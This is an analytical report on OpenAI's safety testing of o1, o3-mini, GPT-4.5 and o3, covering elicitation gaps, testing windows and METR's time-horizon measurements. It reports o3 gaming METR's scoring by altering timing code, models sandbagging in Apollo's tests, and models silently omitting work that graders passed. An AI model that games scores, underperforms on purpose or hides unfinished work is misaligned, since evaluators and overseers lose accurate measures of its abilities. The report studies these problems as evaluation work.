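On the main agentic tasks, OpenAI examined every attempt that its automatic grader had passed, found that the models had silently left out major parts of the work, and withdrew the passes. This was right, but checking only passes can only lower a score. METR counted the failures that a working set-up would have turned into successes, but the card gives no such count. The scaffold also affected results outside METR's tasks. On the virus-sequence search, where o1-preview's result had also depended on the scaffold,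 o1 succeeded in 83% of attempts with one of OpenAI's own scaffolds and 17% with Ranger's.

Independent evidence supports the charge of underelicitation fairly well for autonomy. For cybersecurity, the charge is mostly inferred, and Mowshowitz himself wavered, conceding that the use of another checkpoint made the elicitation problem there less obvious.

### How much a spurious share of 70% could hide

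METR's estimate can be turned into a rough correction. Let *s* be the success rate the testers measured, *f* the share of failures that are spurious, and *c* the share of those spurious failures that would become successes once the testers repaired the set-up. The measured failures make up 1 − *s* of all attempts. Of these, the fraction *f* is spurious, and of those, the fraction *c* is recoverable. The corrected success rate is therefore

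*s + c × f × (1 − s).*

Suppose the model succeeds in 30% of attempts (*s* = 0.30) and fails in the other 70%. With METR's *f* of 0.70, spurious failures make up 0.70 × 0.70, or 49%, of all attempts. If repairs turned half of these into successes (*c* = 0.50), the success rate would rise by 24.5 percentage points, to 54.5%. The values of *s* and *c* are illustrative, and METR's published score was a weighted average over tasks, not a simple success rate.

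| Share of spurious failures that repairs would rescue (*c*) | Corrected rate if 70% of failures are spurious | Corrected rate if 50% are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 42% | 39% |
| 0.50 | 55% | 48% |
| 0.75 | 67% | 56% |

With a danger threshold of 50%, the measured 30% would look comfortably safe. Solving the formula for *c* shows that this conclusion fails at (0.50 − 0.30) / 0.49, or about 0.41. To keep it, a developer would have to show that repairs could rescue no more than about two-fifths of the spurious failures. In the right-hand column, the score stays below the threshold even when repairs rescue half of them, so the conclusion can depend as much on which failures are judged spurious as on how many the repairs rescue.

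An agent that calls its tool correctly may still fail for lack of skill, and some faults take more than a small fix, so the fact that failures are spurious doesn't justify setting *c* at 1. Mowshowitz was too optimistic when he called failures over tool formats very easy to fix, although he was right that removing even some of them would make a big difference. Setting *c* at 1 gives 79%, but the rate could be higher still, because further training could also turn some of the real failures into successes.

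METR's result can't be converted into one of OpenAI's ratings, because the two organizations used different tasks and METR did not test against OpenAI's thresholds. But the result does show that a low score is weak evidence of inability when a high share of the failures are spurious. OpenAI's revised card listed METR's full report as forthcoming. METR published an update on its o1 evaluation on 31 January 2025, eight weeks after users received the model.

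### The o3-mini card

On the same day, OpenAI (2025) published the system card for o3-mini, a smaller and faster reasoning model. This time the company named the tested checkpoints from the start. External red-teamers and the human judges in two persuasion tests had worked with a near-final version, and OpenAI stated that all other results came from the launched version. The card repeated the December argument that the later changes were small and that OpenAI considered the risk recommendations still valid, but the argument now covered far fewer results.

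One exception to OpenAI's summary concerned the most important score in the card. With an internal scaffold for editing and debugging files, o3-mini solved 61% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI disclosed next to the result that this run had used a non-final checkpoint. The launched model, in an open-source scaffold called Agentless, solved 39%. OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium for autonomy, the first of its models to reach that level, because of its performance on this benchmark. The rating must have been based on the 61% score, since o1-preview, which OpenAI rated Low, had scored more than 39%. OpenAI used the higher score to raise the rating, which is the safer way to handle a mismatch between the tested and launched models.

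The new card also gave reason to doubt o1's Low rating for autonomy. OpenAI now reported 48% for o1 on SWE-bench Verified, up from 40.9% in December, again with Agentless. The January runs covered 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If the December runs covered all 500 and o1 failed all 23 excluded tasks, leaving them out would have raised its score only to 40.9 × 500/477, or about 42.9%. Most of the gain therefore has another cause, and a better version of o1 is the obvious candidate. The gain is not a clean measure of the gap between the checkpoint tested for the December card and the model released with it, because OpenAI generally took its comparison figures from the latest versions of its live models, and it had updated o1 since the December card.

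With the same scaffold, o1 did better than o3-mini, yet o3-mini had the higher autonomy rating. OpenAI did not report a score for o1 with the internal scaffold that had helped o3-mini so much. It had said in December that o1 did not support tools for running code or editing files, so the scaffold might not have suited it. Still, Mowshowitz had guessed that o1 belonged at Medium in another category, and autonomy now looks like a plausible candidate. A Medium rating for autonomy would not have blocked the release.

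Naming the checkpoints did not solve the elicitation problem. OpenAI tested whether o3-mini could automate its engineers' work by asking it to reproduce code changes they had made. The model scored 0%. OpenAI suspected that it had followed instructions poorly and misunderstood the tool format, because it kept calling a tool that did not exist despite repeated correction. If nearly all the failures were of this kind, the corrected success rate is roughly the rate at which the model would succeed without these errors, which nobody had measured.

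## Reports of shortened safety testing, and what the dates show (February to April 2025)

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, after giving METR seven days with an earlier checkpoint. Six weeks later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Published dates show that some outside evaluators did have only days. But METR had just as little time to test o1-preview in September 2024, and its next testing periods after GPT-4.5 were longer.

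### Seven days with GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 was the largest language model OpenAI had built, but it was not a reasoning model. OpenAI (2025) said in the system card that the model was "not a frontier model" and did worse than o1 and o3-mini on most of the risk tests.

METR ran quick experiments with GPT-4.5 on its general autonomy and AI research tasks, and the model scored between GPT-4o and o1. METR also applied a new measure, the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. GPT-4.5's time horizon was around 30 minutes.

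METR ran GPT-4.5 in a scaffold it had optimised for o1, a different kind of model. It did not fit the scaffold to GPT-4.5, although that work had mattered most with o1-preview and o1.

OpenAI partly made up for the limited testing time by giving METR a subset of its internal test results and helping METR interpret them. METR's own results agreed with these figures, whereas a badly broken set-up would probably have produced lower ones. METR considered this kind of checking a promising direction for third-party evaluation. The check is limited because OpenAI chose which results to share, and two organisations that both elicit a model poorly can still get similar results.

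METR also cautioned that outsiders can give only limited assurances by testing a fully trained model. It suggested testing models during development, accounting for known gaps in elicitation, and checking for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can. A longer window just before launch would have helped testers account for elicitation gaps and check for sandbagging, but it would not have let them test models during development.

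The short testing window probably did little harm in GPT-4.5's case. OpenAI ran its automated risk tests throughout training, on early post-trained checkpoints and on the launched model, so it avoided the gap between tested and launched models that had undermined the o1 card. GPT-4.5 solved 2% of the professional hacking challenges with 12 attempts at each. OpenAI had rated o3-mini Low for cybersecurity when it solved 21%, so GPT-4.5's Low rating could still have been right even if METR's test was quite weak.

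### What the *Financial Times* reported

Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Cristina Criddle that it had become less thorough as the company came under pressure to release models quickly. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces her article, which appeared on 11 April 2025.

Every specific claim about testing time came from people whom the newspaper did not name. They said that:

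- staff and outside groups had recently had only days for evaluations that used to take several months;
- some testers were getting less than a week with o3, which OpenAI hoped to release the following week;
- testers had been given six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, and had found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

One person testing o3 called the hurry "reckless". A former member of OpenAI's technical staff said it was bad practice to release a different model from the one evaluated.

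Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, said that no regulation required companies to tell the public about dangerous capabilities and that competition would keep them from slowing down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, talked about fine-tuning. Neither of the two named critics said how long any test had lasted.

Testers have good reason to stay anonymous. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, explained in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that companies grant access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". But because the eight people are anonymous, readers cannot tell which of them knew about which tests. An OpenAI engineer, a contracted biologist and an evaluator at a nonprofit could all truthfully report a short testing window and mean different things.

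The GPT-4 story is the article's best argument for long testing. It shows a risk with new abilities, for which nobody has written a test yet, and a more capable model is likely to have more of them. But only the first search for a dangerous ability is slow. Once testers have found it, they can write a test for it and run that test on the next model in a day, so the story does not show that testers needed two months to look for the same abilities in o3.

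### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that this had reduced the time they took. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

OpenAI responded to the complaint about testing earlier versions by saying that the tested checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched. This claim is hard to accept for o1-preview and o1, because OpenAI's own system cards described improvements made after the tested checkpoints.

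By April 2025, however, the complaint was becoming outdated. OpenAI had run most of its o3-mini tests and its final automated tests of GPT-4.5 on the launched versions, though METR still had only an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5.

### What automation can and cannot replace

Automation reasonably answers part of the criticism about shortened testing. A computer can run a fixed set of tests on every new checkpoint, repeat each task many times and grade the answers overnight. This can make testing more thorough as well as faster, since a developer can more easily repeat the whole set on the launched model when doing so takes little staff time.

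Automated testing can also leave less room for new human work. According to GPT-4.5's system card, OpenAI chose not to prioritise a new round of human red teaming and instead reran attacks from red teaming earlier models, reasoning that current models still failed many of them. One set came from attacks on o3-mini.

| Model | Share of answers that were not unsafe, on attacks built against o3-mini |
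|---|---|
| o3-mini | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| GPT-4.5 | 51% |
| o1 | 63% |

OpenAI was not surprised by o3-mini's low score, because the red-teamers had built the attack set against that model alone. By the same reasoning, GPT-4.5 would probably have scored lower than 51% on attacks built against it. Old attacks can show whether known weaknesses remain, but they are a poor way to find a new model's weaknesses.

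Extra attempts don't add new problems either. OpenAI calculated the confidence intervals for its risk tests by resampling the model's attempts at each problem, and warned that the intervals could be too narrow because they largely ignore how much problems differ. In an extreme, invented example, a model always solves seven of 35 hacking challenges and always fails the other 28. Its score is 20% however often the tester repeats the set, and resampling the attempts gives an interval of zero width.

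But the 35 challenges are only a sample of those a model might face. The standard error from that sampling is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 35), or about 0.068, so a 95% interval runs from about 7% to 33%. Rerunning the same challenges would not narrow that interval. It would take more challenges, which can be expensive to create. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one cybersecurity benchmark would require buying unpublished vulnerabilities, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

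OpenAI's reply also covers only OpenAI's own tests. Faster internal testing doesn't help METR adapt a scaffold to an unfamiliar model. It may even leave METR less time to test, if OpenAI releases the model sooner as a result.

### Adler's charge about fine-tuned models

Adler's complaint was about a kind of testing that takes a lot of human work. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. For biology, this means collecting specialised data, such as virology data, and training the model on it before the test.

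Adler argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) that companies underestimate the risks of their models if they never test the most capable versions. Only OpenAI had committed to testing them, which he called "truly laudable". After reviewing the public reports, however, he wrote that it was "not clear" that OpenAI was following through, though he did not claim to know that it had broken the commitment.

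The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had done only limited testing of this kind, fine-tuning an older, less capable model, and had never reported how o1 or o3-mini would score after fine-tuning. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cited the o3-mini system card, where the only fine-tuned result is for GPT-4o on a single biology task.

OpenAI answered that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning, that its methods were the best it could do, and that its reports were transparent about them. It did not say that it had fine-tuned o1 or o3-mini for misuse tests. Its claim of transparency is weak, because readers could discover the gap only by noticing that the only fine-tuned model in the results was old. Adler was therefore right that OpenAI had published no evidence that it was keeping the commitment for its newest models.

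People familiar with these tests told the newspaper that they were expensive, since they required outside experts, special datasets, engineers and computing power. That is one reason not to run them on every model. Another is that users of a closed model cannot retrain it as they please, so the tests are arguably unrealistic, although someone who stole the weights could retrain it. Even if no one steals them, testing a fine-tuned version gives some idea of how much more capability better prompts and scaffolds might later draw out of the model. Conclusions that a model is below a threshold usually include no allowance for such gains.

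A commenter on Adler's post objected that the most capable version of a model does not exist yet on release day, because people keep building better scaffolds. Adler largely agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and do not seem to test even those. Kokotajlo recalled telling colleagues in 2022 that testing for dangerous capabilities would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it. That is too harsh, since a weaker test can still reveal a dangerous capability.

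OpenAI issued a new version of its framework within days of the newspaper report. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported Adler's objection that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. On his reading, OpenAI had dropped a commitment that it had not shown it was keeping.

OpenAI did run such tests later that year on gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could retrain because its weights were public. It tested whether malicious fine-tuning could bring the model to the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR (2025) reviewed the method, but not the model's overall abilities or the decision to release it. The case for these tests is stronger when the weights are public, but OpenAI ran them without an agreed recipe, so the lack of one does not explain much about o1 and o3-mini.

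### The dated record

Dates published by developers and evaluators allow a check of the claim that testing windows have shrunk. The table starts from miclchen's list. OpenAI's system cards confirm the entries for GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-4.5, and SecureBio confirms the entry for GPT-5.5. The Astra figure comes from NPR, and the six-month figure for GPT-4 comes from the *Financial Times*'s unnamed sources. The other entries are less certain because they rest on miclchen's quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports.

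| Model and release | Tester | First access | End of testing | Length | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruiting began August 2022 | – | Six months | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | – | – | "A number of weeks" | February 2024 checkpoint |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teamers | Early March | Late June | About ten weeks before launch | Various snapshots |
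| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 September | 9 September | 6 days | o1-preview |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | – | – | About a week | – |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | – | – | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | – | – | 15 days, or three weeks | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 10 July | 1 August (preliminary results) | Three weeks | Began with a first checkpoint |
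| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 22 September | – | Under a week | Early snapshot |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4 November | 14 November (preliminary findings) | Two weeks | Began with a first checkpoint |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 13 November | – | 8 days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | – | – | 3 working days | – |
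| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 April | 9 April | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | – | – | 4 business days | – |

METR's testing windows grew from about a week in September 2024 and February 2025 to two to three weeks for the next three OpenAI releases. For o3, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days, while METR and The Decoder reported three weeks. Both figures may be right, since three working weeks contain 15 working days. METR's longer window for o3 does not refute the newspaper, which had said only that some testers got less than a week with the model. But METR had already been given windows of about a week seven months before the article.

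The decline from GPT-4 is easier to see in OpenAI's red teaming. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it launched GPT-4, which fits the six months that the newspaper's unnamed sources remembered. Red-teamers had about ten weeks with GPT-4o before its launch and about two months with o1. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI relied on old attacks. If the sources meant this decline, they were describing a real change. The decline did not continue steadily, though. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks on GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, although the team is not independent of OpenAI because Microsoft is a major investor.

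The other two evaluators' latest testing windows are their shortest in the table. The UK institute's eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 probably included six weekdays, compared with three working days for Opus 4.6. SecureBio had six weekdays with GPT-5.5 and four with Astra. These cases are too few to establish a trend, but they are consistent with some testers' statements to Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days instead of weeks.

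Later reporting also describes pressure from release dates. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report from September 2026, describes two employees who worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its models during tests. Executives told them that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The dispute was about monitoring, not the length of the tests, but it supports what the unnamed people said in 2025 about OpenAI's priorities.

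By November 2026 OpenAI was describing a different approach, saying in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements were slowing its releases. That month it also agreed to let a team of six from Apollo Research work inside the company for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

### Why the periods do not form one series

How much testing time fell from GPT-4 to GPT-4o depends on which GPT-4o tests are counted, so a single comparison can easily mislead. GPT-4's testing took six months. OpenAI reportedly spent one week on GPT-4o's framework tests, but outside red teaming of the model lasted ten weeks.

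A developer's internal testing has no clear starting date, because many tests run while the model is still training. More than 100 people red-teamed GPT-4o in four phases, working on changing snapshots of the model, so the calendar length of the red-team period does not show how many hours anyone spent on the version that OpenAI released.

Third-party access usually begins when an evaluator receives a checkpoint, but it may end before release. As miclchen points out, getting access seven days before launch does not mean having seven days to test. The model may also change in the meantime. SecureBio received several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* presents results for the checkpoint that SecureBio was told was the representative launch candidate. Working on the earlier checkpoints may have helped SecureBio prepare, but that time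 was not spent testing the candidate.

The list also includes only models for which somebody published a testing duration. Many other models had outside testing of unknown length, which could have been longer or shorter.

### What a day of access is worth

Two windows of equal length can allow very different amounts of testing. Researchers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that they quickly reach its usage cap and cannot finish large tests before release.

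A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a tester has the model for *D* days and needs the first *d* days to get the set-up working. The connection handles *R* tokens per hour (a token is a short piece of text), *k* testers share it equally, and each test run uses *c* tokens. The number of runs the tester can complete is then

*N = 24 × (D − d) × R / (k × c).*

Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that four testers have seven days and spend two of them on set-up. They share equally a connection that handles 4 million tokens per hour, and each run uses 2 million tokens. Working around the clock for the remaining five days, each tester can complete 24 × 5 × 4 / (4 × 2), or 60 runs.

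| Change | Runs |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Set-up takes half a day instead of two days | 78 |
| Window doubles to 14 days | 144 |
| Tester no longer shares the connection | 240 |

Doubling the testing window more than doubles the number of runs, because the tester sets up only once. In this example, though, a dedicated connection adds more runs than another week would. If the tester used every run on a single dangerous task and every run failed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 5% after 60 runs and about 1.3% after 240.

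Set-up time is the easiest for a developer to reduce, since naming the model's tool formats may be enough. Information from the developer can also make the results more trustworthy. OpenAI answered what METR called an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, and according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. OpenAI has since said that it gives outside testers early checkpoints and selected internal results, and that some testers receive versions with fewer safeguards or direct access to the model's reasoning.

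METR had less time with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max than with GPT-5, but tried to answer a harder question. It wanted to put an upper bound on the abilities OpenAI might reach over the following six months, and relied on its experience with earlier systems and the trend in time horizons. Both came from years of testing other models, so its conclusion rested on much more evidence than it could gather in its two weeks with this one.

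Five days after the *Financial Times* article, Adler used his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, to call for a "minimum testing period" for frontier AI. A minimum would stop a developer from gaining an advantage over its competitors by testing for less time. But if it fixed only the number of days, a developer could comply and still make evaluators share a slow connection to an early checkpoint.

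## METR's limited evaluation of o3 (April 2025)

OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on 16 April 2025, five days after the *Financial Times* report on shortened testing. METR had spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints of both. It warned that its evaluation had been relatively short and had used only simple scaffolds, and that it expected more elicitation could raise the scores. OpenAI rated both models below High in every category it tracked, and METR did not claim that this rating was wrong.

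### OpenAI's three ratings

In its system card for the two models, OpenAI (2025) applied the second version of its Preparedness Framework for the first time. This version tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). As with GPT-4.5, OpenAI repeated its automated tests on the launch candidates. It also tested "helpful-only" versions, which it trained to answer even unsafe requests. In line with its framework, it called the results a lower bound but did not estimate what better elicitation would add.

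OpenAI's models came closest to the High threshold in biology. OpenAI wrote that they were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would meet that threshold, and it expected them to reach it in the near future. On a test of fixing faulty laboratory protocols, only the helpful-only o3 with web browsing beat the median expert score of 42%, and no version reached the experts' consensus score of 54%. A modest gain from better elicitation could have mattered here, but METR tested autonomy rather than biology.

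In cybersecurity, o3 solved 59% of the professional hacking challenges within 12 attempts, while o3-mini had solved 21% in January. OpenAI attributed the improvement to better use of tools and of long runs. But neither o3 nor o4-mini completed either of two simulated network attacks unless OpenAI supplied part of the solution code. In the easier scenario, o4-mini reached every intermediate milestone without help and failed only at the last exploit. OpenAI made 16 attempts per configuration in the easier scenario and 30 in the harder one, so its results are consistent with true success rates of up to about 17% and 10%, respectively. The security firm Pattern Labs found that o3 solved none of its four hard challenges and would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited assistance.

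METR's work is most relevant to self-improvement. OpenAI said that the models handled well-specified coding tasks competently but did poorly on more realistic or open-ended ones. One of those results is hard to call poor: o3 succeeded 44% of the time on the test of reproducing OpenAI employees' code changes, where o3-mini had scored 0%. On PaperBench, which asks a model to replicate published AI research from scratch, o3 scored 18%, five points below o1. OpenAI gave no reason for the drop, which may reflect a real weakness in o3 or a set-up that suited it badly.

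### What METR measured

According to OpenAI's summary of METR's report, METR received some of OpenAI's internal results and help interpreting them, as it had for GPT-4.5. OpenAI also says outside assessors got the final launch candidates, but it describes METR's work as an evaluation of earlier checkpoints.

METR's main result was a time horizon for each model, the measure it had also used for GPT-4.5. METR calculates it from software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, by fitting a curve to the model's chance of success on a task that takes skilled humans *t* minutes. One way to write the curve is

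*p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ).*

When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success, so *h* is the time horizon. The exponent β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports in *METR Time Horizons* that METR runs each model about eight times per task, using one standard scaffold for most models and slightly modified versions for o1-preview and o1.

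METR estimated a time horizon of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. According to OpenAI's summary, METR found that the models' capabilities exceeded those of other public models and its own projections from earlier trends. In a later table, METR (2026) gave the original o3 estimate as 94 minutes, with a 95% interval of 48 to 165, and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released seven weeks before o3, at 56 minutes. METR's trend at the time was a doubling every seven months, which would have raised the time horizon from 56 minutes to about 66 over those seven weeks. The o3 estimate is well above 66 minutes, although 66 lies within its interval.

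The models did less well on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems. o3 did worse than some other models on the five problems METR used, though it completed some tasks longer than four hours in the broader suite that no earlier model had done well on. Five problems are too few to conclude much from. OpenAI may also have trained o3 on tasks more like those in the broader suite than those in RE-Bench, in which case the time horizon would somewhat overstate its research ability.

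### The caveat and OpenAI's reply

In a warning quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and had "only tested the model with simple agent scaffolds". METR expected that "more elicitation effort" could produce higher scores.

"Relatively" needs some explanation, because METR had more than twice as long with o3 as with o1-preview or GPT-4.5. TechCrunch's comparison was with o1. The work involved makes the complaint easier to understand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results, describes the current procedure:

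1. METR sets up access and sorts out any unfamiliar behaviour in the developer's interface.
2. It tries scaffolds on a small development set of tasks and fixes spurious failures.
3. It runs the model on a separate, larger test set, with six attempts per task. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but broken infrastructure or faulty tasks often force a restart.
4. Human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and correct the scores.

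METR says a standard measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks, so fifteen days was enough for one but left little time to keep rewriting the scaffold. METR had good reason to expect that rewriting would help, since earlier rewrites had raised the scores of both o1-preview and o1.

Apollo Research had a similar problem with the same release. It planned up to five attempts per model in its sabotage tests, but for operational reasons some tests got fewer, sometimes only one, and some o3 tests produced no result. Apollo called its assessment a conservative lower bound.

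METR's warning concerned the limits of its own test. By OpenAI's account, METR did not take the results to mean that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. TechCrunch quotes METR's view that capability testing before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". According to TechCrunch, OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety, though METR had not accused it of doing so. The two organisations agreed about the limits of test results, since OpenAI had also called its scores a lower bound.

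METR's result would have to be far too low to threaten the self-improvement rating. OpenAI contrasts the roughly one-hour problems in its job interviews with real research projects, which take from a month to over a year. A month is about 170 working hours, more than 100 times o3's measured time horizon. Even if the ability to do a week's work were enough for a High rating, o3's time horizon would have to be about 27 times longer than measured. This is only a rough check, because time horizons and OpenAI's thresholds measure different things, but nothing in METR's experience with o1-preview or o1 suggests that better scaffolds would bring a gain of that size. OpenAI's conclusion on self-improvement was probably right, despite METR's caveat.

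### Counting the cheating

METR also found o3 "reward hacking", which means exploiting the scoring system to get a high score instead of doing the task. The model did this in roughly 1% of attempts overall but much more often on some tasks. In one RE-Bench problem, the model has to speed up an operation on a graphics chip. In five of 24 runs of this problem, o3 tampered with the scoring code, for example by altering the timing functions to record an implausibly short runtime.

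METR scored every successful hack as zero. This prevents cheating from inflating the result, but it also assumes that the model would have failed if it had tried honestly. Suppose that, on a pass-or-fail task, a model cheats in five of 24 runs and passes honestly in eight. Scoring the hacks as zero gives a success rate of 33%. Dropping those five runs gives 42%, and accepting them as passes gives 54%. If the result is used to conclude that the model falls below a capability threshold, 33% is the least cautious figure, since the model might have passed some of those five runs honestly.

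Because o3 cheated in only 1% of attempts, whether the hacks count as successes has little effect on its time horizon. Suppose that o3's success rate falls from 50% to 35% when tasks become twice as long, which makes β about 0.9. If accepting the hacks added one percentage point at every task length, the new 50% mark would fall where the original curve gave 49%. Solving (*t/h*)ᵝ = 0.51/0.49, where *h* is the original horizon and *t* the new one, gives an increase of about 5%, or four minutes on top of o3's 90. The effect would be larger if the hacks were concentrated on long tasks. The problem had grown a year later, when METR (2026) had the final checkpoint and raw chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol but its measurement still depended heavily on how it treated cheating.

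The hacks also raised the possibility of sandbagging, which would make a measured score too low in a way that a better scaffold would not fix. METR noticed no sign of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs, but according to OpenAI's summary, sandbagging would not necessarily be visible in outputs, and detecting it reliably will probably require access to a model's internal reasoning. Apollo's results give some support to the concern, because o3 sometimes sandbagged in one of its tests even when Apollo had given it no goal to pursue. In a section added to the online card in April 2026, OpenAI reported that monitors that could read a model's reasoning were substantially more informative than those that saw only its actions.

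### The higher figure of January 2026

When METR re-measured o3 in January 2026, its estimate of the model's time horizon rose by 29%, from 94 to 121 minutes, with a new interval of 74 to 201. METR had changed its tasks and software at the same time, so the increase does not by itself confirm that the first measurement was too low. It had removed 15 of its 170 tasks, updated 53 and added 73, for a total of 228. It had also moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

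METR ran o3 on all four combinations, which makes it possible to separate the two changes.

| o3's time horizon | Vivaria (old software) | Inspect (new software) |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new tasks account for the rise. They added 22 minutes to the estimate with the old software and 41 with the new. Changing the software lowered the estimate by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by three on the new ones. METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

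METR's time horizon estimates also rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 18% for Claude Opus 4, but fell by 35% and 57% for two early versions of GPT-4. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The 29% rise for o3 fits this pattern, so it gives no reason to think METR had elicited o3 unusually badly.

The intervals do not settle the matter either, because their overlap between 74 and 165 minutes is weak evidence for or against a change. METR calculates them by resampling tasks as well as runs, so they show how far an estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. But the old and new suites share 155 tasks, some of which METR updated, so the two estimates are not independent.

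A clean test of METR's caveat would keep the model and the tasks fixed and improve only the elicitation. The closest available comparison is in the top row of the table, where o3 did worse with the newer software. The difference in success rates was statistically significant, and METR took it as reasonable evidence that o3 was somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and the prompts. A routine software change, not intended to raise or lower the score, thus moved the time horizon by about a sixth. That supports METR's view that scaffolds mattered for o3, but it does not show how much a serious elicitation effort would have added in April 2025. The version of o3 may also have changed, since METR's first tests used earlier checkpoints and the later ones presumably used the public model. In March 2026, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so 121 minutes may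 not be its final figure.

### A stronger o3 than the one users received

The best-known mismatch between the tested and released versions of o3 concerned advertised benchmark scores. The released model was weaker than the tested one, whereas OpenAI had released a better version of o1 than the one it had tested for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had previewed o3 in December 2024 with a result on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI models. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reports 75.7% within the test's usual spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives estimated costs of $200 and $20,000 per task, respectively.

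The released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI confirmed that this model was different from the preview and that the public version did not offer the preview's level of computing power. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but it had not trained the public o3 directly on the puzzles and had tuned it for chat and other products. These differences make it impossible to say how much of the gap between the preview's and the released model's scores was due to computing power alone.

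At the high reasoning setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks and got 82% of them right. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the easier tasks tended to come back first, so the score probably overstated o3's ability. A safety tester would have to worry about underestimating the model instead. Counting every missing answer as a failure gives about 30%, which would make the high setting look weaker than the medium one. But if o3 could have solved all 63 missing tasks, it would have scored about 93%, so the run cannot support an upper bound on its ability.

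In December, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to The Decoder. The released model scored closer to 10% in Epoch AI's own test in April, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. The news site BusinessGhana quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying in December that the higher figure came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". It also reports that OpenAI published a lower score in December that matched Epoch AI's. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power or a different subset of the problems. The gap is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI misreported its result, though anyone who remembered only the 25.2% figure would have expected too much of the released model.

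Neither figure is a precise measure of mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the institute corrected or removed 42% of the problems in June 2026 because of errors. Epoch AI was also not fully independent of OpenAI. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems and has access to them and their solutions, except for a holdout set.

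OpenAI reports no risk tests of the o3 preview, which outperformed the released model and had a much larger computing budget. The o3 results in its system card come from the launch candidates and helpful-only versions. Had the risk ratings relied on tests of the preview, the mismatch would have been less worrying than o1's, because testing a stronger version errs on the side of caution. Omitting the preview is defensible for misuse by customers, who could not buy that configuration. It is harder to defend for AI self-improvement, because a developer could use its most expensive configuration for its own research without releasing it.

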